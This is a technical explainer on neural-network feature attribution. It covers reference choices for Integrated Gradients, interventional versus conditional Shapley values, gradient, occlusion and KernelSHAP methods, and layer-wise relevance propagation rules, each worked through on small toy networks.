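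*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the same problem. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level and the reference are both 0, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar no credit for the prediction of high risk, although such a level would be fatal. In photographs, a black reference gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, and a reference of any other single colour does the same to parts of that colour. A reference of zeros can also be hard to notice. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular shortcut with no reference setting, implicitly uses one.

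An all-zero reference would be odd for DNA. A network typically receives four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with the number for the letter present set to 1, so four zeros would stand for no letter at all. In their simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues instead use the background frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at every position. This reference represents an average stretch of background and needs only one run of the method, but no real sequence has three tenths of an A at a position. Their alternative is to shuffle the original sequence several times and average the attributions over the results. Each shuffled sequence has one actual letter at every position and the same letter counts as the original, but shuffling mostly breaks up the short functional patterns that proteins recognise. Shrikumar and colleagues report sensible results with both references.

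Photographs have no such natural background. One option is the mean of the dataset, but Sarpong and Commey note that for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this is a uniform grey image, which is hardly typical of the collection. A blurred copy of the photograph comes closer to what people mean by missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that a blurred baseline favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring and so gets little credit. The same article tries the valid image farthest from the original, which avoids this problem entirely. But that image is close to a photographic negative and contains much information about the original, so it doesn't represent missing information.

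A random-noise reference does not consistently miss any one pixel value, but a single noisy image will match the original at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noisy images fixes this. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on a depression classifier with two references. One was all zeros, representing no brain signal. The other was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which kept the general statistics of a recording but destroyed its structure over time. Running both is sensible when neither is clearly right, because a finding that appears with only one needs to be reported as depending on that reference.

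Real examples are another option, but the user has to choose which ones. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) discusses this choice for pathology slides, where the inputs are vectors that another network has computed from patches of tissue. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning in that representation, and the dataset mean leans toward the more common class. A random sample may come from the same class as the slide being explained, which leaves little difference to explain. The paper therefore compares a slide with a tumour to patches from slides without one. This makes the heatmaps clearer, partly because it narrows the question to what distinguishes this slide from healthy tissue.

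Averaging over many real examples makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than zeros did. But the user still has to choose the distribution, and an average can hide differences between references. In the product example, the reference (1, 0) gives attributions of (0, 1), and the reference (0, 1) gives (1, 0). Their average is (1/2, 1/2), the same as the attributions from the single reference (0, 0).

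### The route from reference to input

For Integrated Gradients, choosing a reference doesn't determine the path from it to the input. If the path in the product example starts at (0, 0) and raises x1 fully before x2, then x1 gets 0, because its slope is zero while x2 is 0, and x2 gets 1. The total is still 1. Most software uses a straight line and doesn't offer a choice, which is reasonable as long as the model's output is meaningful along that line.

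*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) examines a network that helps to classify Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up a learned vector for each value. A straight line from 0 to 2 copies doesn't work as a path for this network, because it passes through values such as 0.7, which have no vector and therefore no output or gradient.

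One can instead draw the line between the vectors, but it can then cross regions where training never constrained the network. Niwarthana and colleagues take a real person without the disease as the reference and move to the patient through a chain of genotypes from the training data, each a near neighbour of the last. The attributions still add up to the total difference, but the points between two neighbours remain unobserved, and two variants with equal effects on the model may get different scores if they change at different steps. The method also needs a dataset dense enough to supply the intermediate genotypes.

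### What it means for a feature to be missing

Shapley methods need the model's output for subsets of the features, so the user has to decide how to fill in the rest. The interventional, or marginal, value function keeps the chosen features at their values and fills in the others from background data, without regard to the values kept. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes this as an average of f(X) given do(X_S = x_S), where S is the set of features kept and "do" means that someone sets them to their values, as in an experiment. This version gave body mass index an attribution of zero in the mortality model. The conditional value function, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses, fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the ones kept.

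The two agree when features are independent. To see why they otherwise differ, suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, with both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. The model is f = x1, and the input is (1, 1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to explain. Shapley values credit each feature with the change in output when it is added, averaged over the possible orders of adding the features.

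If x1 arrives first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 under either definition, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. If x2 arrives first, the credit depends on the definition. Under the interventional one, x1 is still a random draw from the background, so the expected output stays at 0.5 until x1 arrives, and x1 gets the full 0.5. Under the conditional one, knowing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is 1, so the expected output rises to 1 immediately and x2 gets the 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives (0.5, 0) for interventional values and (0.25, 0.25) for conditional ones. As with body mass index, the conditional values credit a feature that the model never uses.

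Computing the interventional values, however, requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. This caused no problem for f = x1. But a second model, g = 11·x1 − 10·x1·x2, also returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so no amount of such data could distinguish it from f. At (1, 0), g returns 11, while f returns 1.

| Model | Interventional values of x1 and x2 | Conditional values of x1 and x2 |
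|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| g = 11·x1 − 10·x1·x2 | 3 and −2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

When x1 arrives first in g, the background supplies x2 = 0 half the time, and the expected output jumps to (1 + 11)/2 = 6. When x2 then arrives, the output falls to 1. As a result, x1 gets a large positive score and x2 a large negative one, for a prediction only 0.5 above average. Both scores are correct for g as a formula, but they mostly reflect its behaviour at a point where training did not determine its output. That behaviour matters if the model might receive such an input; otherwise it is a distraction.

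Features in real data are rarely perfectly equal, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree with related features such as age and years of employment. Replacing them independently will produce a 20-year-old with 30 years at work. Niwarthana and colleagues object to KernelSHAP for genotypes for the same reason, because it creates combinations of variants that never occur together.

Conditional values avoid these inputs, but they depend on a conditional distribution that is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* acknowledges. The analyst has to estimate it with another model, and that model's errors affect the attribution.

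Neither convention nor expert opinion settles the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values. The same paper calls the conditional version standard, whereas *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default. In Sarpong and Commey's summary of the debate, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values in almost all cases, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional values test the model on inputs that never occur in the data.

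The interventional version is the better starting point for a question about what the model does with its inputs, such as a refused borrower's. Sarpong and Commey also suggest it as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of conditional values added when features are linked by construction. It can be simpler to treat such linked features as one. If x1 and x2 in the example form a single feature, it gets 0.5 for both models under both definitions, and the calculation uses only combinations of values that occur in the data. The analyst can then no longer say which of the two mattered, but the data couldn't have supported such a claim anyway.

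Interventional values also depend on the choice of reference. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) shows that, with a finite set of background cases, they are the average of the values obtained by using each case as the only reference. Changing the background data therefore changes the question being answered. If a bank uses all its past applicants as background, the scores explain why this applicant did worse than the average applicant. With only approved applicants, they explain how this applicant differs from people who got a loan, which is probably closer to what the applicant wanted to know.

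## Computing gradient, path and Shapley attributions

After choosing the output, the features and the reference, an analyst can compute most attributions in a few lines of code. The table shows what five methods return for the three small networks with a reference of zero. In the last column, n is the number of features and m is the number of steps, which the user chooses.

| Method | Minimum at (3, 2) | Saturated at (1, 1) | Threshold at 11 | Runs of the network |
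|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | one forward, one backward |
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 11 | one forward, one backward |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 | n + 1 forward |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | m forward, m backward |
| Shapley values, exact | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2ⁿ forward |

The amounts to divide among the inputs are 2, 1 and 1 for the three networks. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values sum to the correct amount on all three, although they split the minimum network's output differently. Each of the other methods gives the wrong total on at least one network.

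### The gradient at the input

Gradient saliency gives feature xi the score |∂f/∂xi|, the absolute slope of the output f with respect to xi. Simonyan and colleagues justify this by treating the network as a linear model near a given image. In the notation of *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), the class score near that image is S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at that image.

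In the minimum network at (3, 2), both hidden neurons are active and the output is h1 − h2. The input i1 feeds both neurons, so its slope is 1 − 1 = 0. The input i2 feeds only h2, with a weight of −1, so its slope is 0 − (−1) = 1. The saturated network's only ReLU is off at (1, 1), so both slopes are 0. The threshold unit is on at 11 and has a slope of 1.

These numbers are sensitivities, like the coefficients in the investor's formula, rather than shares. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a share has the units of the output.

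Sensitivities are still the right quantity for some tasks. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial examples, where an attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues used their sensitivity maps as a starting point for outlining objects in images, without training a separate model to do it.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xi · ∂f/∂xi, which gives the score the units of the output. According to Ancona and colleagues, it began as a way to sharpen heatmaps. The method assumes that the slope is constant between x and zero.

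This happens to be true for the minimum network. Shrinking (3, 2) toward zero keeps i1 larger than i2, so the slopes remain (0, 1), and the scores (3 × 0, 2 × 1) = (0, 2) add up to the output. It is false for the threshold unit, because the slope is 0 everywhere below 10. The method still applies the slope of 1 all the way down to x = 0 and returns 11 × 1 = 11. The score also jumps from 0 at x = 10 to 10.01 at x = 10.01, while the output rises by only 0.01. In the saturated network the slopes are zero, so the scores are too.

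Shrikumar and colleagues saw this jump in their simulated DNA data. The score for a short binding pattern rose suddenly once the match passed a certain strength, and it hardly distinguished good matches from better ones. As a result, some weak matches scored far too high. On handwritten digits, however, gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients, and they concluded that saturation and thresholding are not common problems there.

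### SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added, so it needs one backward pass per copy. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* groups it with the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity. In the threshold unit, the averaged gradient rises gradually near x = 10, where the plain gradient jumps. In the saturated network at (1, 1), both scores stay at 0 if the noise is too weak to push the sum of the inputs below 1.

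Like the gradient, Guided Backpropagation sets the backward signal to zero at any ReLU that was off in the forward pass, but it also does so wherever the signal arriving from above is negative. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that it can therefore miss features that lower the output. It can also miss features that raise it. In the minimum network at (3, 2), the signal reaching h2 is −1, so the method discards it and returns (1, 0). The gradient is (0, 1), because i2 is the only input that would raise the output. In the saturated network, the signal reaching the ReLU is always −1, so the scores are zero for every input, even where the true slopes are 1.

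Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a convolutional network, which are grids of activations that each respond to some pattern across the image. It weights each map by the gradient of the class logit, averaged over all positions in the map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Users conventionally choose the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. The heatmap is coarse because that layer's grid is much smaller than the image. Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation scores, but like those scores, it misses negative signals. None of the three small networks has a convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM doesn't apply to them.

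### Switching features off

Occlusion measures a feature's effect directly, as f(x) − f(x with xi set to its replacement value). Zeiler and Fergus applied it to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how they moved a grey square across the picture in fixed steps. Recording the highest-scoring class at each position of the square also shows which classes the network confuses with the object.

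The method needs no gradients but does need a forward pass for every feature or patch. Ancona and colleagues cite a more elaborate perturbation method that can take hours for a single image.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and treats the resulting change in output as that feature's share. In the minimum network, removing either input lowers the output from 2 to 0, so each input scores 2 and the scores add up to twice the output. In the saturated network, removing either input changes nothing, so both score 0, but covering both with one patch would give the patch a score of 1. Patch size matters in photographs for the same reason, and in one example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches picked out the main subject.

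LIME fits a simple linear model to its on-off samples, g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn, where zi is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the fit as minimising the squared error, weighted by how close each sample is to the original input, plus a penalty for complexity. Switching off a word sets its count to zero, and switching off an image region replaces it with the average of its neighbours.

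LIME's designers chose the weighting by rule of thumb, yet it can determine the scores. With equal weights and no penalty, a fit to all four on-off combinations of the saturated network's inputs gives each input 0.5. If the weights are so concentrated around (1, 1) that (0, 0) hardly counts, both scores fall to 0, as with occlusion. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that nothing guarantees that the region LIME explores extends beyond the flat part of the function.

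### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along the whole straight line from the reference x′ to the input x:

ai = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

The integral is the average slope with respect to xi as α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The method therefore assumes that all features move from the reference to their input values together, in fixed proportion.

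In the minimum network, the line runs through the points (3α, 2α). The first input is always larger, so the slopes are (0, 1) throughout and the result is again (0, 2). In the saturated network, the inputs at α are (α, α). Their sum stays below 1 until α = 0.5, so each slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so each input gets 0.5. In the threshold unit, 11α exceeds 10 only in the last eleventh of the line, so the average slope is 1/11 and the attribution is 11 × 1/11 = 1.

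Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

ai ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xi, for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 1, the formula evaluates the gradient only at the input, so with a zero reference it reduces to gradient times input. This assumes that the slope is constant between the reference and the input. As m increases, the formula relies less on that assumption and more on the network's actual slopes along the path.

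### How many steps

The threshold unit is a hard case for this sum because its output changes only along a short stretch of the line. The exact attribution is 1.

| Steps | Points where the unit is on | Attribution | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1,000% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.2 | 120% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 300 | 28 | 1.03 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1.001 | 0.1% |

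The completeness gap is the sum of the attributions minus the actual difference in outputs. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks that model the Earth system, divides the gap by that difference to get a percentage, as the table does. The check takes almost no compute, since the two outputs need only one forward pass each. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that every user run it and increase the number of steps if the totals don't roughly match.

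A large gap always means a poor approximation, but a small gap doesn't guarantee a good one. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the integral summed over all features, so errors in individual features can cancel. Suppose a network subtracts one threshold unit from another, f = max(0, x1 − 10) − max(0, x2 − 10), and the input is (11, 11). The exact attributions are (1, −1). Approximating the integral with one step gives (11, −11), which is wrong by a factor of eleven even though the gap is zero.

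A second check is to double the number of steps and compare the scores. *GNN-VIEW* does this by correlating the attributions from m and 2m steps. In the two-unit network, going from one step to two changes the scores to (5.5, −5.5), which exposes the problem. But doubling can miss an error that the gap reveals. The single threshold unit gets 1.1 with both 10 and 20 steps, while the gap still shows an error of 10%. It makes sense to run both checks, though even together they can miss an error. With 10 and then 20 steps, the two-unit network gets (1.1, −1.1) both times with no gap.

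*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests a related method that attributes the output to routes through the network. Besides the overall gap, it compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. On 1,012 images of a 3, the overall gap was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest number of steps. At 64 steps, the ranking of the top contributions overlapped by more than 0.9 with the ranking at 512 steps on the vast majority of images.

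The error is usually inversely proportional to the number of steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured this for a causal variant of the method and found that each doubling of the steps roughly halved the relative gap. Evaluating the slope at the middle of each interval can be more accurate, and *GRALIS* (2026) gives an error bound for this midpoint rule. The bound requires the slope to change smoothly along the line, but in a ReLU network the slope jumps. With five intervals, the midpoints for the threshold unit are 1.1, 3.3, 5.5, 7.7 and 9.9. All are below 10, where the slope is 0, so the attribution is 0.

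Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Later work reports a similar spread:

- For AlexNet, an older image classifier, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) settled on 128 steps after comparing smaller numbers with 300.
- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 on language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral levelled off at around 500 steps, while Qwen was more variable, and the experiments used 1,000 for it.
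- *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 references and 2,048 for the other five. That made 73,216 gradient evaluations in the final calculation, against 262,144 if every reference had received 2,048.

A paper on another model is therefore weak justification for using the same number of steps. Fewer steps make an interactive tool such as *GNN-VIEW* respond faster, so it is tempting to use too few. With 4 steps, the completeness gap in *GNN-VIEW* still varied considerably.

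### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee give the formula for Shapley values, here with n features:

φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain feature i. The value function is v, and the first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. In the small networks, an absent feature is set to zero.

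In the minimum network, if i1 is added first, the output stays at 0. Adding i2 then raises the output to 2, so i2 gets all the credit. In the other order, i1 gets it all, so the average over the two orders is (1, 1). In the saturated network, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages 0.5. The threshold unit has one input and therefore one order, and that input gets 1.

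Both methods satisfy completeness, but they disagree over the minimum network because they examine different inputs. Integrated Gradients evaluates the network only at points where i2 is the smaller input. Shapley values use the outputs at (3, 0) and (0, 2), which are both zero because one input is missing. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give i2 everything, since the minimum depends on both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at (1, 3) and call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The choice is less subjective once the question is definite, because the attribution (0, 2) is better for finding which input currently limits the output, while (1, 1) is better for finding whether the output needed both inputs.

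Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, exceeding a million at twenty features. Averaging over a sample of feature orders reduces the computation, but a single order for an image of 100 by 100 pixels still takes about 10,000 runs of the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, compared with at most a few hundred for Integrated Gradients.

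### KernelSHAP and the number of samples

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression. It fits the same linear model as LIME, drops the complexity penalty and gives a subset of size s the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. It also fixes φ0 at the output with no features present and makes the scores add up to the remaining difference. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all subsets included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With ten features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five about 0.0014. A nearly empty or nearly full subset thus counts far more, because it comes closer to isolating the effect of a single feature.

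In the minimum network, the scores must add up to 2. The two one-feature subsets have equal weight and an output of 0, so the regression minimises φ1² + φ2², which gives scores of 1 and 1. In the saturated network, the scores must add up to 1 and the one-feature outputs are 1, so the regression minimises (φ1 − 1)² + (φ2 − 1)², which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, but KernelSHAP uses the interventional one, assuming that the features are independent. A further shortcut replaces the absent features with their average values and runs the model once. This is exact only if the model is linear in those features, and it can change the scores considerably for a network with thresholds.

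In practice KernelSHAP samples subsets, and users have to decide how many. The completeness gap can't guide that choice, because the regression forces the scores to add up, making the gap zero even with far too few samples. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examine how much the estimates vary across repeated runs. In their tests, almost all the error came from this random variation rather than bias. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but they recommend the original because the unbiased version needed more than 20 times as many samples on each of four datasets.

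The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any score is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores range from −0.1 to 0.3, the 1% limit is 0.004. An analyst who finds a standard deviation of 0.02 after 1,000 samples is at five times the limit and should expect to need 25 times as many samples, or 25,000. One can estimate the standard deviation of a score by splitting the samples into several equal runs, computing the variance of the score across runs, dividing it by the number of runs, and taking the square root.

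Covert and Lee also reduced that number by evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement, in which the present and absent features trade places. This reached the same accuracy with about a ninth of the samples on average, though the reduction ranged from a factor of 2.5 on gene data to almost 14 on credit data. The number of samples understates the computation needed when the background consists of many cases, because each subset takes one prediction per case. With 100 background cases, 25,000 subsets take 2.5 million predictions.

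## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP needs no sampled subsets and no steps along a path. It runs the network forward once and then backward once, with division formulas of its own in place of derivatives on the way back. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers whose output f(x) is positive if the picture contains a certain object and negative if it doesn't. They wanted to break this output into one score per pixel,

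f(x) ≈ R1 + R2 + … + RV,

where a positive score is evidence for the object and a negative score is evidence against it. An output of zero means that the classifier is undecided, so the scores count from zero and LRP needs no reference input. For a classifier that returns probabilities, Bach and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.5 first.

### Conservation

LRP gives a relevance score to every neuron and every pixel. Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to be the same in each layer, from the output f(x) down to the pixels. They describe the backward pass as messages sent along the network's connections. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends to its inputs must add up to that relevance. If every neuron meets both conditions, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

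Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the relevance, as Bach and colleagues point out. They use a linear classifier as a counterexample, but the output neuron of the minimum network shows the same thing. At (3, 2), h1 contributes 3 to the output and h2 contributes −1, for a total of 2. One could divide the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, which gives 1.5 to h1 and 0.5 to h2, but h2 then appears to support an output that it lowers. The actual contributions, 3 and −1, also add up to 2 and make more sense as relevance scores.

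Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints, and they accept that "different algorithms with different resulting solutions may be admissible".

### The algorithm

The simplest rule, now usually called LRP-0, divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed in the forward pass. If neuron i has activation ai and a connection of weight wij to neuron j, its contribution is zij = ai·wij. Neuron j adds up these contributions and its bias to get zj. The relevance of neuron i is then

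Ri = Σ (zij / zj) · Rj,

where the sum runs over all the neurons j that i feeds into. For the minimum network at (3, 2), the calculation goes as follows.

1. Run the network forward and store the activations: h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and o = 2.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the logit being explained, here 2. In a network with several classes, set all the other outputs' relevance to 0.
3. Divide this relevance among the hidden neurons. The contributions are 3 and −1 out of a total of 2, so h1 gets 3/2 × 2 = 3 and h2 gets −1/2 × 2 = −1.
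4. Do the same for each hidden neuron. All of h1's input comes from i1, so i1 gets its 3. The inputs i1 and i2 contribute 3 and −2 to h2, for a total of 1, so h2's relevance of −1 becomes −3 for i1 and 2 for i2.
5. Add up what each input received. The result is 3 − 3 = 0 for i1 and 2 for i2.

Each negative contribution reverses the sign of the message. The input i2 lowers h2, and h2 lowers the output, so i2 receives positive relevance. The ReLU needs no separate step because LRP passes a neuron's relevance through its activation function unchanged. Bach and colleagues note that the activation function therefore doesn't have to be differentiable.

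LRP usually starts from the logit of the predicted class. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that starting from the true class may be more useful when the prediction is wrong. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016, last revised 2019) shows how to program LRP, using a street photograph for which the image network VGG-16 gives a logit of 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". The code keeps the 11.0 and sets the logits of the other 999 classes to zero.

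Montavon reduces each layer to four operations. For the lower layer of the minimum network, they are:

- compute the totals zj, which are 3 for h1 and 1 for h2;
- divide each neuron's relevance by its total, sj = Rj / zj, which gives 3/3 = 1 and −1/1 = −1;
- send these quotients back through the weights, ci = Σ wij·sj, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for i1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for i2;
- multiply by the activations, Ri = ai·ci, which gives 0 and 2.

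The third operation is the same as ordinary backpropagation through a linear layer. A programmer can therefore compute it with the gradient function of PyTorch or similar software, as long as the code treats the quotients sj as constants. This makes convolutional layers as easy to handle as fully connected ones. It also makes LRP fast, and Samek and colleagues put its speed at hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

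### Five propagation rules

LRP-0 can produce very large relevance messages when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 100 and −99.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. The total is 0.1, so LRP-0 assigns 1,000 to the positive input and −999 to the negative one. The messages still add up to 1, but their size mostly reflects how close the total was to zero. The other rules handle near-cancellation in different ways. In the table, a superscript plus keeps only the positive part of a number, and a superscript minus only the negative part.

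| Rule | Share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i | Negative contributions | Weak or conflicting contributions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zij / zj | count as much as positive ones | can produce very large messages | gets its share |
| LRP-ε | zij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) | count as much as positive ones | shrink toward zero | gets its share; ε absorbs more |
| LRP-γ | ai·(wij + γ·wij⁺), divided by the total of such terms | count less as γ grows | usually matter less, because positive terms dominate | gets its share |
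| LRP-αβ, with α − β = 1 | α·zij⁺/zj⁺ − β·zij⁻/zj⁻ | have a separate weight, β | cannot cancel in the denominator | joins the side that matches its sign |
| zB, for bounded inputs | xi·wij − li·wij⁺ − hi·wij⁻, divided by the total of such terms | never arise, because all terms are zero or positive | cannot cancel in the denominator | left out |

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator. With ε = 1, the two large messages above fall to 90.9 and −90.8. They add up to 0.09 because ε has absorbed the rest of the relevance. Samek and colleagues consider this loss useful because it removes neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory and makes the heatmap sparser. The right ε depends on the size of the layer's totals. A value of 1 changes little when they are around 100 but removes most of the relevance when they are around 0.1. Montavon sets ε to a fraction, such as 0.1 or 0.25, of their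 typical size.

LRP-γ comes from a later overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019). It enlarges the positive weights before dividing up the relevance, on the assumption that evidence for an output should count more than evidence against it. LRP-αβ, one of the original rules, treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it leaves out negative contributions, and LRP-γ approaches this setting as γ goes to infinity. Both rules assume that the input activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU.

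At the input layer this assumption often fails, because image software usually shifts pixel values so that some are negative. The zB rule applies only to this layer and uses the lowest and highest values that pixel i can take, li and hi. A pixel with a positive weight gets credit for being above its minimum, and one with a negative weight gets credit for being below its maximum. In Montavon's handwritten digits, black is −1 and white is 1, so a black pixel with a negative weight gets credit for not being white. His heatmap for a 3 has two red bars in the empty space beside the digit, where extra strokes would turn it into an 8.

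For the minimum network at (3, 2), the rules give these results:

| Rule | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Relevance of i1 and i2 | Sum over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 and −1 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 and −0.67 | 0.5 and 0.67 | 1.17 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 and −0.73 | 1.17 and 0.83 | 2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.4 and −0.4 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
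| LRP-0, then zB with bounds 0 and 5 | 3 and −1 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 2 |

The row for γ = 1 comes from doubling the positive weights. The hidden neurons then contribute 6 and −1 to the output neuron, for a total of 5, so h1 gets 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 and h2 gets −0.4. The inputs contribute 6 and −2 to h2, for a total of 4, so i1 gets −0.6 from h2 and i2 gets 0.2. Adding the 2.4 that i1 receives through h1 gives (1.8, 0.2).

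All the rules except LRP-ε conserve the output, but credit moves from i2 to i1 and even becomes negative for i2. The setting α = 1, β = 0 gives i2 no credit, although i2 is the smaller input and so determines the output. This happens because i2 raises the output only by weakening h2, which the rule has already discarded as a negative contribution. The setting is therefore a poor choice for networks expected to rely on such double negatives, or for showing evidence against a class.

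LRP-αβ also has two notations. Bach and colleagues add the β term and require α + β = 1, while Samek and colleagues subtract it and require α − β = 1. So α = 2, β = −1 in the first notation is the same rule as α = 2, β = 1 in the second. Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2 as their example, which at the output of the minimum network would give h1 and h2 a relevance of 1 each. This conserves the total but again gives h2 positive relevance even though it lowers the output.

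### Where the relevance goes missing

Biases are the main reason why LRP scores often fail to add up to the output. Under LRP-0, Bach and colleagues show, the messages that neuron j sends to its inputs add up to

Rj · (1 − bj/zj),

so the bias bj takes the fraction bj/zj. In the saturated network at (1, 1), this fraction is 1. The hidden neuron is off and contributes 0, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias of the output neuron. The bias takes everything and both inputs get 0.

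In the threshold unit at x = 11, LRP-0 gives x a relevance of 11 and the bias −10. If the bias doesn't count in the denominator, x gets 1. Samek and colleagues count the bias, while Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) leave it out of their formulas in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, so they can present LRP-0 as fully conservative. The choice matters less for α = 1, β = 0, which ignores the negative bias here and gives x a relevance of 1 either way.

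Leaving out the bias doesn't help with the saturated network, because the only remaining contribution to the output is 0 and the rule has to divide 0 by 0. Bach and colleagues also mention redistributing each bias's relevance to the neuron's inputs. With an equal split, the output neuron's relevance of 1 goes to the hidden neuron, and the two inputs then get 0.5 each. This result looks right, but the relevance has passed through a hidden neuron whose output is 0.

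LRP-αβ can fail to conserve relevance even without biases. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron sends twice its relevance to its positive contributors and subtracts the surplus from the negative ones. In the minimum network, h1 has a relevance of 4 and no negative contributors, so it sends 8 to i1 with nothing to offset the surplus. The inputs get (4, 2), which adds up to 6 instead of 2. A program therefore needs a special case for neurons whose contributions all have the same sign.

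### Pooling and products

Some layers don't consist of weighted sums and need their own rules. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest activation in each small region. Samek and colleagues give all the relevance to that activation, but Montavon treats the layer as if it averaged the region, which spreads the relevance over several positions. The two conventions produce heatmaps of different sharpness.

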